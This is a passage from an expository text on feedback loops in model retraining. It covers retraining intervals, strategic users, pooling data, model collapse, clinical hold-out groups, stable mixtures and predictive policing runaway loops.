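Slow responses can also hide the danger of a longer interval, because Hardt's ratio of successive changes no longer isolates b when the response keeps changing across rounds. In the overshooting loop with s = 0.25, the model moves from 0 to 0.25 and stays there. The ratio is 0, so the team would conclude that there is no feedback and a longer interval is safe. If the team then waited ten rounds between retrainings, a disturbance of 0.01 would grow to about 1.6 within five retrainings.

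How much frequent retraining helps also depends on the pattern of the delays. If three equal groups each respond to a different one of the last three models, as in the credit simulation, the overshooting loop neither settles nor diverges under constant retraining. Starting from 0, it repeats 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. A team that relies on people responding slowly also has no control over how fast they respond. If s rose from 0.25 to 0.6, perhaps because a navigation app began to send alerts, the multiplier under constant retraining would go from 0 to −1.4.

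### When users anticipate the retraining

People who know a model will change may plan for it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the slower party effectively moves first. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write messages that get past that filter. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers adapt weekly, a message that beats today's filter is of little use, so spammers do best with messages that will still work after the filter has reacted. Ride-share drivers have exploited a fast algorithm this way by logging off together until prices surged and then returning.

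Zrnic and colleagues prove that a decision-maker that updates its model much more slowly than users adapt can reach the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss after users have adapted. If it updates much faster than they adapt, it ends up at the outcome users would choose if they moved first. Both sides prefer the outcome of fast updating in a logistic regression where people can change their features but not their true outcomes. With other losses, either side may prefer to move first or second. The proofs assume a large difference in speed and users who learn well from experience.

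*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reports a conflicting result. In its model, institutions that readapt faster are more likely to end up in their least preferred outcome. The paper suggests that the results may differ because its model has many institutions adapting alongside the users, while Zrnic and colleagues model a single decision-maker. For now, theory gives no general reason to expect that retraining faster than users adapt will help or hurt.

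### What waiting costs

A model keeps making known errors until the team retrains it. Suppose a bank retrains yearly and finds after a month that its model overstates the risk of some applicants. It will overcharge them for another eleven months. By the time the bank retrains, the higher rates will have caused some defaults, so the new data will make the overestimates look partly correct.

In the slow loop with s = 0.25, waiting ten rounds between retrainings instead of retraining every round raises the total error from 10 minutes to about 76 minutes. The total error is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between predicted and actual watch time when the loop starts with a prediction of 0 and data that agree with it.

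Training models without deploying them avoids some of the drawbacks of waiting longer between releases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such updates private, because only a deployed model changes the data. A team can fit a private model every day, see where its predictions differ from the deployed model's, and correct a serious error by hand before the next scheduled release. A correction that reaches users is still a deployment, so the team should expect it to affect the data.

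### Choosing an interval

The amount of data needed limits how often a model can be retrained. With 10,000 visitors per round, the slow loop's typical error stays at 0.23, as in the earlier example. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 53,000 visitors per round, so a platform with 10,000 suitable visitors a week would need to wait five or six weeks between rounds.

The team then needs to measure how fast the population responds, which it can do by holding one model fixed for a few rounds and watching the average outcome. In the overshooting loop with s = 0.25, suppose outcomes have settled at 1 under a prediction of 0, and the team deploys a prediction of 1. The average falls by 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42 minutes. Each change is three quarters of the one before, so the team can infer that s = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The average will fall by 0.75/0.25 = 3 minutes in total, so b = −3. If users don't affect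 one another, the team can keep a randomly chosen group on the old model to measure how much of the movement is outside drift. The team can also use the measured response speed to decide how long a trial must run before it can judge a model by its loss after the data have settled, which Kehrenberg and colleagues call the long-term performative risk.

If b is negative, the loop settles only if the share that has responded by the time of retraining is below 2/(1 − b), and it settles fastest when that share is 1/(1 − b). For b = −3, these values are 50% and 25%, so with s = 0.1, retraining every three rounds is close to ideal and retraining every seven makes the loop diverge.

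If b is between 0 and 1, retraining every round is quickest, and the only reasons to wait are noise and the cost of deployment. Moderate waits add relatively few rounds. In the slow loop with s = 0.25, retraining every three rounds halves the error after 12 retrainings over 35 rounds, while retraining every round takes 27 retrainings over 27 rounds. If b is above 1, no retraining interval works, and the team needs a penalty that pulls the model toward a fixed reference.

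Some teams can't retrain early because outcomes such as loan defaults or graduations take years to be known. By then the whole population may have responded to the model, in which case the slowness of its response no longer damps an overshooting loop. The team then has to add damping itself by moving the model only part of the way to each new best fit.

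## Keeping old data and data no model has influenced

A team can also damp a loop through its choice of training data. Pooling the latest data with data from earlier deployments damps an overshooting loop without moving the fixed point. Adding data that no model has influenced can stop a runaway loop as well, and it moves the fixed point toward the outcome that would occur without the model.

### Pooling data from earlier deployments

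Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, train each new model on a weighted mix of the data from several past deployments. The simplest version gives equal weight to the last two:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, ½D(θₜ) + ½D(θₜ₋₁)).

Once the model stops changing, all the pooled datasets have the same distribution. Pooling therefore has the same stable points as full retraining, and it can't remove an error that persists at one of them.

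In the simple loop, pooling the last w rounds with equal weight replaces θₜ in the update with the average of the last w models. The loop then settles if b is between −w and 1. Under self-negating feedback, the errors in successive datasets tend to be in opposite directions, so averaging cancels much of the error. Under self-reinforcing feedback, the errors are in the same direction, and older data only slow the model's movement. The table shows the factor by which the size of the error changes per round in the long run.

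| Data used | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Last two rounds | 1.22 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
| Last four rounds | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| All rounds | Error gone after round 4 | Shrinks ever more slowly | Grows ever more slowly |

Keeping all the old data is equivalent to taking a step of 1/k in round k. These shrinking steps bring the slow loop almost to a halt, but they work well for the overshooting loop. Starting from 0, the overshooting loop produces models of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, then reaches its fixed point of 0.25 in the fourth round.

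Khorsandi and colleagues measure feedback differently from the original theorem, by bounding how much the probabilities of data points can change when the model's predictions change. They combine this bound with two properties of the loss in one constant, c = √ε × M/γ, where ε is the sensitivity on the new measure, M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to a prediction, and γ is the curvature of the loss. Full retraining converges when c < 1, and they construct a loop in which it converges no faster than cᵗ. They state that, under a slightly stricter sensitivity condition, training on the last two rounds converges whenever c < 2/√3, about 1.155.

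The proof relies on successive changes shrinking, which doesn't happen in some self-reinforcing loops. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, the loss is squared error, and every case gets the same prediction p, restricted to between 0.49 and 0.51. If the actual probability of a yes is 0.5 + 1.1(p − 0.5), then c is 1.12, which is within the new limit. With two rounds pooled, the changes still eventually grow by about 7% per round until p reaches one end of its range, where it stops only because no permitted prediction fits better.

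The same paper shows that, under the original theorem's assumptions, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee an error multiplier below half of εβ/γ, even with an added pull toward the last model. This limit applies to the worst case. In the overshooting loop, εβ/γ is 3, so the limit is 1.5, but keeping all the data still makes the loop settle.

Khorsandi and colleagues simulated a lender using a public credit dataset. Rejected applicants drew new values for the features they could change. The lender trained on data from the latest round, the last two, the last four, the most recent half, or all of them. The researchers measured how much each model's loss changed when the data responded to it, averaged over 500 runs. Training on two rounds instead of one nearly halved this change early on, and some of the benefit remained after 50 rounds. Larger windows brought smaller and smaller further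 reductions, while computing time and memory grew in proportion to the window. Part of the improvement follows from how it was measured, because pooling rounds makes successive models more alike, so the data shifts less in response to each new one.

### Mixing in uninfluenced data

Suppose a share q of each round's training data is uninfluenced, perhaps because a platform shows some videos at random. In the simple loop the best fit to those data is 1, the watch time without any help from the model. The update becomes

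θₜ₊₁ = q × 1 + (1 − q)(1 + bθₜ) = 1 + (1 − q)bθₜ.

The error multiplier falls to (1 − q)b, as it does with the outside data in Lee and Zrnic's model. The fixed point moves to 1/(1 − (1 − q)b).

| Uninfluenced share q | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.7; never settles | 0.81; settles at 5.3 | 1.35; never settles |
| 0.5 | −1.5; never settles | 0.45; settles at 1.8 | 0.75; settles at 4 |
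| 0.8 | −0.6; settles at 0.63 | 0.18; settles at 1.2 | 0.3; settles at 1.4 |
| 1 | 0; settles at 1 | 0; settles at 1 | 0; settles at 1 |

The runaway loop again needs a share above one third, while the overshooting loop needs one above two thirds. The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty of weight λ = q/(1 − q) toward a fixed reference, the best fit to the uninfluenced data. This reference has an advantage over an old model because the team can refit it to fresh uninfluenced data every round without bringing back the instability that comes from resetting the reference to the latest model.

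Whether the new fixed point is an improvement depends on what the prediction is for. Drivers want a delay forecast that comes true. In the overshooting loop that forecast is 0.25, and adding uninfluenced data moves the model's forecast away from it. A platform that wants to know how good a video is, or a doctor who wants to know a patient's risk without extra treatment, needs the uninfluenced value, which is 1.

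### When a model generates its own training data

Developers who train language and image models on web data face a related loop, because some of the text and pictures online came from earlier models. Hardt analyses it for unlimited data and perfect fitting. Let Pₜ be the probabilities that the current model gives to each possible next word, and P* the probabilities in human text. If a share q of the new training data is human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the next model learns the mixture:

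Pₜ₊₁ = qP* + (1 − q)Pₜ.

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = (1 − q)(Pₜ − P*).

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − q. Generated text reproduces the model's errors without amplifying them, so the model converges to P* with any constant positive share of human text.

Many developers keep their old data, however. Suppose each round adds r units of human text and g units of generated text to a pool, so that q = r/(r + g), and nobody removes anything. The current model already matches the pool, whose size is Nₜ, so adding its output leaves the pool's probabilities unchanged. Only the new human text moves them:

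Nₜ₊₁Pₜ₊₁ = (Nₜ + g)Pₜ + rP*

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = (1 − r/Nₜ₊₁)(Pₜ − P*).

The pool grows by the same amount every round, so r/Nₜ₊₁ is roughly q/t. The logarithm of the remaining error is then about −q(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), or roughly −q log t, so the error shrinks only like t^−q.

For q = 0.1, cutting the error tenfold takes about 22 rounds if the developers use only the latest model's output and about 10¹⁰ rounds if they keep everything. If they keep everything and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, about two thirds of the initial error remains after 100 rounds, compared with 0.003% if they use only the latest output.

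Developers who can tell human text from generated text can do better than both schedules by keeping all the human text and only the latest generated text. With one unit of human text and nine of generated text added per round, the generated share of the training set falls from 90% in the first round to 56% in the seventh, by which time the error has fallen more than tenfold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real data helped. However, old human text can go out of date.

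### Experiments on model collapse

Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which can ruin a generative loop by itself. A phrase expected to appear once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it is missing, a model that fits the data exactly will never produce it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the outputs have very little variety.

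The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model then wrote continuations of passages from that text, and the next generation trained on them. When generations after the first trained on none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the real text a higher probability. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse. The researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so the decoding method may have removed some of the variety in the text.

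Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, kept the whole real dataset and added images from the latest model in a chosen ratio. They prove that retraining settles if it starts close enough to the best model and there are less than about half as many generated images as real ones. The limit is lower if the model can't fit the real data well. Retraining can also settle above this limit. In Hardt's calculation, a model that can fit its data exactly settles at any ratio.

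In one set of experiments, a diffusion model trained on 50,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10 stayed stable at every ratio up to one generated image per real one. On 70,000 faces from the FFHQ dataset, the same kind of model was stable only with fewer than one generated image for every two real ones. Training on generated images alone made the models diverge on both datasets.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier experiments had replaced old data with new, whereas data on the internet accumulate. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which served as the real data. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch, either on that dataset alone or on it plus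 all the earlier data. The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

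Replacing data did far more damage at a temperature of 0.3 than at the usual 1.0. A model picks likely words more often at the lower temperature, so this result supports the suspicion about beam search. The improvement under accumulation probably came from extra training steps, since the pool was larger. But size alone doesn't explain the difference between replacing and accumulating data, because the GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 when the researchers replaced the data with an entirely generated dataset as large as the accumulated pool.

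Accumulation also kept the loss steady over eight rounds for a model that generates molecular shapes. For an older type of image generator trained on celebrity faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major respects, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

### How accumulation preserves an early error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference between replacing and accumulating with linear regression. Real data arrive only in the first round, and each later round adds outcomes generated by the latest model plus fresh random noise. If Eᵢ is the noise in round i, the error in the model after n accumulated rounds depends only on

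E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n.

Round i's data make up 1/i of the pool when they arrive, so their noise is weighted by 1/i. The expected squared error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's. If new data replace the old, every round's noise has full weight, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The noise in the first dataset, E₁, keeps its full weight forever. The first model fits this noise, the data it generates reproduce it, and so does every later addition to the pool. Accumulation therefore prevents collapse but also preserves the original error. A systematic mistake in the first dataset, such as a wrongly labelled category, would persist in the same way. Fresh uninfluenced data can correct it, but only at the t^−q rate if the pool keeps everything.

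### Disagreement over how much real data is enough

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bounded-error result beyond linear regression. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation can keep a model close to the truth even as the share of real data in the pool approaches zero. Their proof assumes a sufficiently smooth family of models and enough data in each round. They also construct families that break these conditions, where the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, although the original data are still in the pool.

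Other work seems to conflict with this. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% generated data can halt a model's progress. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding small, fixed shares of real data doesn't stop collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025) contrasts the view that any lasting share of generated data causes collapse with results about whether the error grows without limit.

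The set-ups also differ. As Barzilai and Shamir point out, the analysis behind strong model collapse covers a single round of training in which some labels come from a fixed bad source. Such a source can keep the error above a certain level however much data the team collects. But in a retraining loop with fresh real data, the source of the generated data can improve along with the model.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyze sampling error and fresh real data together. They repeatedly estimate the mean and spread of a normal distribution from a pool of real and generated points, without knowing which are which. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the values of r/Nₜ₊₁ sum to infinity over all rounds, which is also Hardt's condition. Any constant share of new real data satisfies it, and the share can even shrink to zero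 if it does so slowly enough.

Turgeman and Tirer show that the estimated mean converges as fast as possible while less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly beyond that. A likely reason is that the squared initial error falls like t^−2q, while ordinary squared sampling error falls like 1/t, so the initial error limits the speed of convergence when q is below one half. For q = 0.1, making the squared error ten times smaller takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

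### Hold-out groups

Clinical risk scores can distort the data used to retrain them. QRISK3, for example, estimates cardiovascular risk. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe blood pressure drugs, which lower that risk. A new version trained on the resulting outcomes would underestimate how dangerous high blood pressure is without treatment.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients before each update. Doctors treat this group as usual, and the team trains the next version only on these patients' outcomes. This is q = 1 in the simple loop, and retraining gives 1 whatever b is, because the old model has no effect on the new one. The score then predicts what would happen without it, so outcomes among patients who do get a score should differ from the prediction.

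Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the hold-out group, because the reasons their doctors didn't treat them may also affect their risk. Doctors could also apply what they learn from other patients' scores to held-out patients. Assigning all of a doctor's patients to the same group reduces this problem.

A larger hold-out group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

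k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients, n is the size of the hold-out group, k₁ is the average cost for a held-out patient, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Suppose that, compared with a perfect score, having no score adds 0.002 cases of illness per patient, and a score trained on n people adds 0.5/n. For N = 400,000, the extra cases come to about

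0.002n + 200,000/n.

The best size is 10,000, with about 20 extra cases in each group. A hold-out group that is 9,000 too small leads to about 200 extra cases in total, compared with about 50 for one that is 9,000 too large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise advise choosing a size on the high side. The best size in this example grows with the square root of N, so a population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large.

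They also worked through a realistic case, a score for pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For updates five years apart, with about 400,000 pregnancies in between, they estimated a best size of 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total. A more flexible method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. Both estimates use synthetic data for how accuracy improves with n. The calculation also overstates the benefit of treatment, because it multiplies treated patients' risk by 0.37 when aspirin leaves 63% of the risk. Correcting this error could change the best size.

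The ethical objection is that held-out patients go without help the hospital has reason to think is useful, while the benefit goes to later patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives, keeping an ageing score or retraining on influenced data, harm more people because every patient gets a less accurate score. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the total harm from either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With hold-out groups and more frequent updates in larger populations, it can grow like N^(2/3).

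They accept that hold-out groups can't be used where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, and consider them easier to justify where usual care is often adequate, as with tooth decay. But they compare total harm, which doesn't establish that a hospital may make particular patients bear that harm without asking them. Clinical trials normally require consent for that reason.

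## Randomising over models and actions

A team can add randomness to a retraining loop in two places. It can draw the deployed model at random from several candidates, which can settle loops that no single model would, but does little to make the result correct. It can also randomise the actions that follow from a prediction, such as which video to show or which district to patrol. The training data then cover choices the model would not have made, which can correct errors that the loop would otherwise preserve.

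### A loop with no stable model

In the toy school example, every student gets the same prediction θ, and the school offers help if θ is 1/2 or less. The outcome is 1 with help and 0 without it. Full retraining therefore swings the prediction between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

Training on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, makes the swings shrink towards zero. Under squared loss, each new model is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5. From the third model on, every second one is exactly 1/2, and the ones in between approach 1/2 from above. Farina and Perdomo use this example too, but their formula puts every model at or below 1/2. That can't be right, because every student would then graduate and the average would rise above 1/2.

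The models now barely differ, yet the outcomes still switch between 1 and 0. What has settled is the mixture. A mixture is stable to within a tolerance ε if no single model would have had an average loss more than ε lower on the data that the mixture produces:

E[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ min over θ′ of E[Risk(θ′, D(θ))] + ε,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from the mixture. Suppose the school uses 1/2 half of the time and 1/2 + a the other half, for some small positive a. Half of the outcomes are then 1, so the best single prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The mixture's loss is higher by only (a + a²)/2, which the school can make as small as it likes.

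The loss doesn't measure what happens to the students. Under this mixture, half of them get no help and fail. If the school deployed 1/2 every time, everyone would get help and graduate, but the squared loss would still be 1/4. Deploying 1/2 is the performative optimum, but it isn't stable, because a team that retrained on the resulting data would replace 1/2 with 1.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

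When the data respond smoothly to the model, a stable point exists under mild conditions, but finding it may be infeasible. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but researchers know of no efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

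The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining loops. Take any continuous function T for which someone wants a fixed point, a value x with T(x) = x. Now construct a loop in which the best fit to the data from x is

(1 − λ)x + λT(x).

This equals x exactly when T(x) = x, so the loop's stable points are the fixed points of T. A small λ keeps the best fit close to x, which brings the loop's εβ/γ down towards 1. Any method that could find stable points in all such loops could therefore find fixed points of all such functions, although a smaller λ requires a more accurate answer.

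The problem stays hard with squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model, if each parameter has an upper and a lower limit. For a tolerance of 0.001, it is already hard when εβ/γ is 1.07. Without the limits, a linear loop's fixed point can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The hard part is working out which parameters end up at their limits.

Anagnostides and colleagues also show that the number of retrainings needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters for a method that learns only the best fit to each deployed model's data. These are worst-case results, so typical loops may be easier. A loop with one parameter is easy for any b. An efficient algorithm also exists if εβ/γ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the tolerance.

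### Stable mixtures from no-regret algorithms

Allowing mixtures removes the difficulty for convex losses. Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret algorithm produces a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that Regret/T goes to zero for any sequence of data, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the next data point. The proof compares the equally weighted mixture of all T models with an arbitrary alternative θ*.

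1. The mixture's disadvantage against θ* is the average over rounds of E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).
2. Replace each of these expected values with the difference actually observed on zₜ. The algorithm fixed θₜ before zₜ was drawn, so the error from this replacement averages zero in every round, whatever happened earlier.
3. What remains is the algorithm's average observed loss minus that of θ* on the same data. By definition, this is at most Regret/T.

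The mixture is therefore stable to within Regret/T on average over the random data. The proof doesn't require feedback to be weak or smooth, because the algorithm's regret bound holds even for the worst possible data.

Training on the whole history is a no-regret algorithm if the loss has curvature of at least γ and gradients no larger than G. The gap is then at most G²(log T + 1)/(2γT). In the school example, this bound is 0.056 after 100 rounds, and the actual gap is 0.025. Gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√t needs only a convex loss, but its gap shrinks more slowly, like 1/√T. Full retraining on only the latest data is not a no-regret algorithm. In the school example, it is wrong in every round, with a loss of 1, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4.

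The same argument applies when the data depend on every model deployed so far. It also applies when several organisations' models affect one another, provided that each organisation runs a no-regret algorithm. In every version, the alternative model is evaluated on the data the deployed models produced, not the data it would have produced.

A team must also make sure that people respond to the model it drew, not to the mixture as a whole. Drivers on the same road respond to one another, so a navigation app would have to draw one model each day and use it for every driver.

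### Finding a mixture in few deployments

No-regret algorithms may need thousands of deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. Their algorithm narrows down a region of candidate models:

1. Deploy a model near the centre of the region and collect a batch of data.
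2. Average the gradient of the loss over the batch. It points in the direction in which the loss on those data rises.
3. Discard the candidates on that side of the deployed model, and repeat until the region is tiny.
4. Without any further deployments, compute weights for the deployed models so that no single alternative beats the mixture by more than ε.

With one parameter, this is bisection. In the school example, the algorithm deploys 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625 and so on, moving back towards 1/2. After ten deployments, roughly equal weights on the first and last models give a gap of about 0.0005. Training on the whole history takes more than 7,000 rounds to reach a gap that small.

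Bisection also settles the overshooting and slow loops, and the team can use it without knowing b, as long as it can see whether outcomes are above or below the prediction. If the team limits predictions to between −10 and 10, the slow loop's deployments are 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. The eighth is within 0.1 of the fixed point, while full retraining takes 44 rounds to get that close. The overshooting loop gets that close on its sixth deployment, but its second deployment predicts a delay of 5 minutes and is wrong by 19.

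The last few steps need a lot of data because watch times are noisy. When the slow loop's prediction is 9.84 minutes, the average watch time is only 0.016 minutes higher. If watch times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the standard error of their average is as large as that difference even with 400,000 visitors.

For small tolerances, no method can do much better in the worst case. Farina and Perdomo show that for any convex function, there is a loop in which deploying a model reveals only the function's value and slope at that point. The average of a stable mixture then nearly minimises the function, so known limits on how quickly convex functions can be minimised also apply to deployments. This is discouraging for large models, because even a model with 100 parameters could need several hundred deployments, and Farina and Perdomo mention a platform that can deploy a few dozen times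 a year.

If the loss is strongly convex and εβ/γ is at most 1, the team can average the parameters of the mixture's models to get a single stable model to deploy. The mixture must meet a slightly stricter form of stability, which the algorithm's mixtures do when the batches are large enough. Averaging doesn't work in the school example because the average of 1/2 and 1/2 + a is above 1/2, so nobody gets help and every student fails.

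The guarantees need a convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which some single model always beats the mixture by at least 1/4.

### What a stable mixture is worth

A stable mixture can still predict badly. The table shows the three test loops after 1,000 rounds of training on the whole history, with a starting prediction of 0 and limits of −10 and 10.

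| | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 0.25 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Mixture's average prediction | 0.25 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| Average outcome | 0.25 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Prediction that would come true | 0.25 | 10 | −2 |

All three mixtures are stable to within 0.04, but only the overshooting loop's predictions are accurate. In the slow loop, the mixture's predictions are half a minute too low on average. No single model would have done noticeably better, because each model's outcomes followed its own prediction.

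A more extreme mixture shows the weakness more clearly. Suppose the platform in the slow loop chooses at random between predictions of −2 and 2. The outcomes are −0.8 and 2.8, so the average squared error is 1.04. The best single prediction for these data is 1, but its average squared error is 3.24, so the mixture is stable even though its average prediction is 0, the average outcome is 1, and the fixed point is 10. Whenever b is above 0.5, a wide enough spread of predictions makes a mixture stable whatever its average. The stricter form of stability rules this out in the slow loop, where only predictions close to 10 satisfy it.

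Even the stricter form does not help in the runaway loop. The prediction rises until it reaches the upper limit of 10, where the outcome is 16. No permitted prediction is closer to 16 than 10 is, so the model counts as stable with a squared error of 36. Yet 10 has the highest performative risk of any permitted prediction, whereas −2 would have no error. Bisection also ends at 10. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can maximise the performative risk in the worst case. A team can spot this failure by checking whether a prediction stays at its limit while the outcomes stay beyond it.

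### Patrols that confirm themselves

When a model decides where an organisation looks, the data contain little or nothing about the places it didn't choose. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this with a simple model of a police officer who patrols one of two areas, A or B, each day. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

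If both areas have the same crime rate, new records split, on average, in the same proportion as the patrols, so they reproduce whatever split already exists. This is like a loop with b = 1 and no outside signal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With more balls at the start, the long-run split tends to stay closer to the initial one, even if the initial records were misleading.

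If the officer finds a crime on 10% of patrols in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols in B eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. Leaving chance aside, the number of records in B grows as the number in A to the power 1.1. If each area starts with one ball, the officer would have to record about ten billion crimes in A before B had ten times as many. Until then, luck in the early draws matters much more than the difference in crime rates.

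The runaway is faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, starting with one ball for each incident on record, 609 for the first area and 379 for the second. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per day, to imitate a limited training window. The areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. The same happened when they replaced the second area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 incidents on record, although the first area's correct share was then 61.0%.

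Including crimes that residents report can limit the error, because these reports don't depend on where the officer went. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and no records expire, the paper's formula gives the first of the two busiest areas 59.9% of patrols in the long run, still above the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

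### Correcting for the model's choices

The proposed fix is to discard more records from the areas that police visit more. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the second ball is the other colour. If p is the share of red balls, the chances of adding a record for A and for B are

p × λ_A × (1 − p) and (1 − p) × λ_B × p,

where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The patrol shares appear equally in both expressions, so the new records reflect only the crime rates.

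For example, suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 9 from each. The department can instead keep every record and divide each area's count by the probability that a patrol is sent there, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B.

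Ensign and colleagues also tested the fix on PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crimes will occur. They simulated a year of retraining it on the previous 180 days of data, and ran the simulation 300 times. Without the fix, patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct values. With it, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct shares.

The fix works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. In the simulation, the department chose areas with probability proportional to predicted crime. In practice, departments using PredPol send officers to the areas with the highest predictions. If an area has no chance of a patrol, no crimes are discovered there, and weighting cannot correct for the missing discoveries.

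Known probabilities are just as useful on the video platform. It can pick a tenth of its visitors at random, show them the video with a prominence that doesn't depend on its prediction, and train only on their watch times, as with a hold-out group. However, this makes the estimate of the average watch time noisier. With 10,000 visitors in total, its standard error is 0.32 minutes instead of 0.1.

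### Exploration on large platforms

Recommender systems usually explore in a more targeted way. One common method, Thompson sampling, replaces each predicted score with a random draw from the range of plausible scores. The range is wide for new videos, so some of them rank high by chance, and the model gets the data it lacks about them.

Companies find the benefit of exploration hard to measure. An ordinary experiment compares users who get exploration with users who don't, but both groups choose from the same videos. When exploration helps a new video succeed, the comparison group sees it too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore split both the users and the videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. In one group, Google reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had enough positive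 responses, and the researchers counted only the positive responses it received afterwards.

Exploration led to 119% more videos earning over 100 positive responses within a week. Over three months, it led to about 50% more videos passing each of the thresholds of 10,000, one million and ten million. This suggests that the ordinary system had been missing popular videos as well as obscure ones.

The evidence that users benefited is less direct. In a separate test, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop was larger when more of the catalogue was hidden and grew over time. But removing videos at random isn't the exact opposite of adding newly discovered ones.

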